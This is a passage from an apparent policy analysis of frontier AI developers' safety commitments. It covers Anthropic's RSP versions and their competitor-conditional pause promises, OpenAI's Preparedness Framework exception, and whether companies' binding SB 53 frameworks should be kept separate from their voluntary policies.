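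These grades are expert opinions, and a different panel might have been more generous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's views, because readers can compare the old and new policies.

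Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the company's commitments have depended partly on its competitors.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also includes commitments for cases where Anthropic is confident that other developers are following its recommended safety standards. But if two companies were equally advanced and neither trusted the other's safeguards, both could follow this policy without having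 to stop.

The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments and that Meta had also backslid. The case against OpenAI is weaker. The reviewers pointed to an exception in its Preparedness Framework for cases where a competitor has weaker safeguards, which could make a pause shorter or less likely. It is fair to say this weakened OpenAI's commitments, but not that it voided them, because the framework still has its rule on halting development of Critical models.

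Axios carried a reply only from Mistral, a French developer with a failing grade, which argued that the index penalized open models but did not address the finding about pauses. Anthropic had already given its reasons in the RSP, writing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the result could be "a world that is less safe". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

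Anthropic's argument has some merit if competitors are close behind and have weaker safeguards. But every leading company can say this about the others, and the reviewers worried that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a pause that it is merely free to make. The argument is much weaker for short pauses. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not depend on competitors, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

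### One document or two

Supporters of separate documents can argue that a legal text should stay stable while a company's practice changes. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In April, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. If the RSP were Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have to publish and justify each material change within 30 days.

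This would not be much of a burden, because Anthropic already publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the changes. A better argument for a separate policy is that it lets a company set ambitious goals. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals it calls "not hard commitments", and in April it reported achieving two of them. If the company could be penalized for missing a goal, it would probably choose easier ones.

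The two documents can also cover different levels of harm. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, which are far above SB 53's threshold. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on the dangers it considers most important, and handles the statute's definition separately.

The main objection, from Gallagher, is that a company can keep its strongest promises out of the legal document. In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. About two months later, it dropped the RSP's unconditional promise on training and deployment. It published an explanation the same day (Anthropic, 2026), but SB 53 probably did not require one, because Anthropic had designated the FCF as its legal framework. OpenAI also keeps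 separate documents, so it has similar freedom over promises that appear only in the PF.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, but the first only justifies removing promises a company cannot keep, not putting the ones it can keep beyond the law's reach.

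The legal document can cover risks that the voluntary policy's thresholds leave out, so it is not simply a minimum that the policy builds on. The FCF covers cyberattacks and manipulation, but the RSP's thresholds cover neither. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework likewise covers manipulation, while the thresholds in its voluntary policy do not.

A company could keep two documents and avoid much of the problem by putting firm rules within its control in the legal document and goals it might miss despite an honest effort in the voluntary policy. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analyzing a riskier internal model is specific enough for the legal document, as is OpenAI's rule on halting development of Critical models. Either company could still change such a rule, but it would have to publish its reasons.
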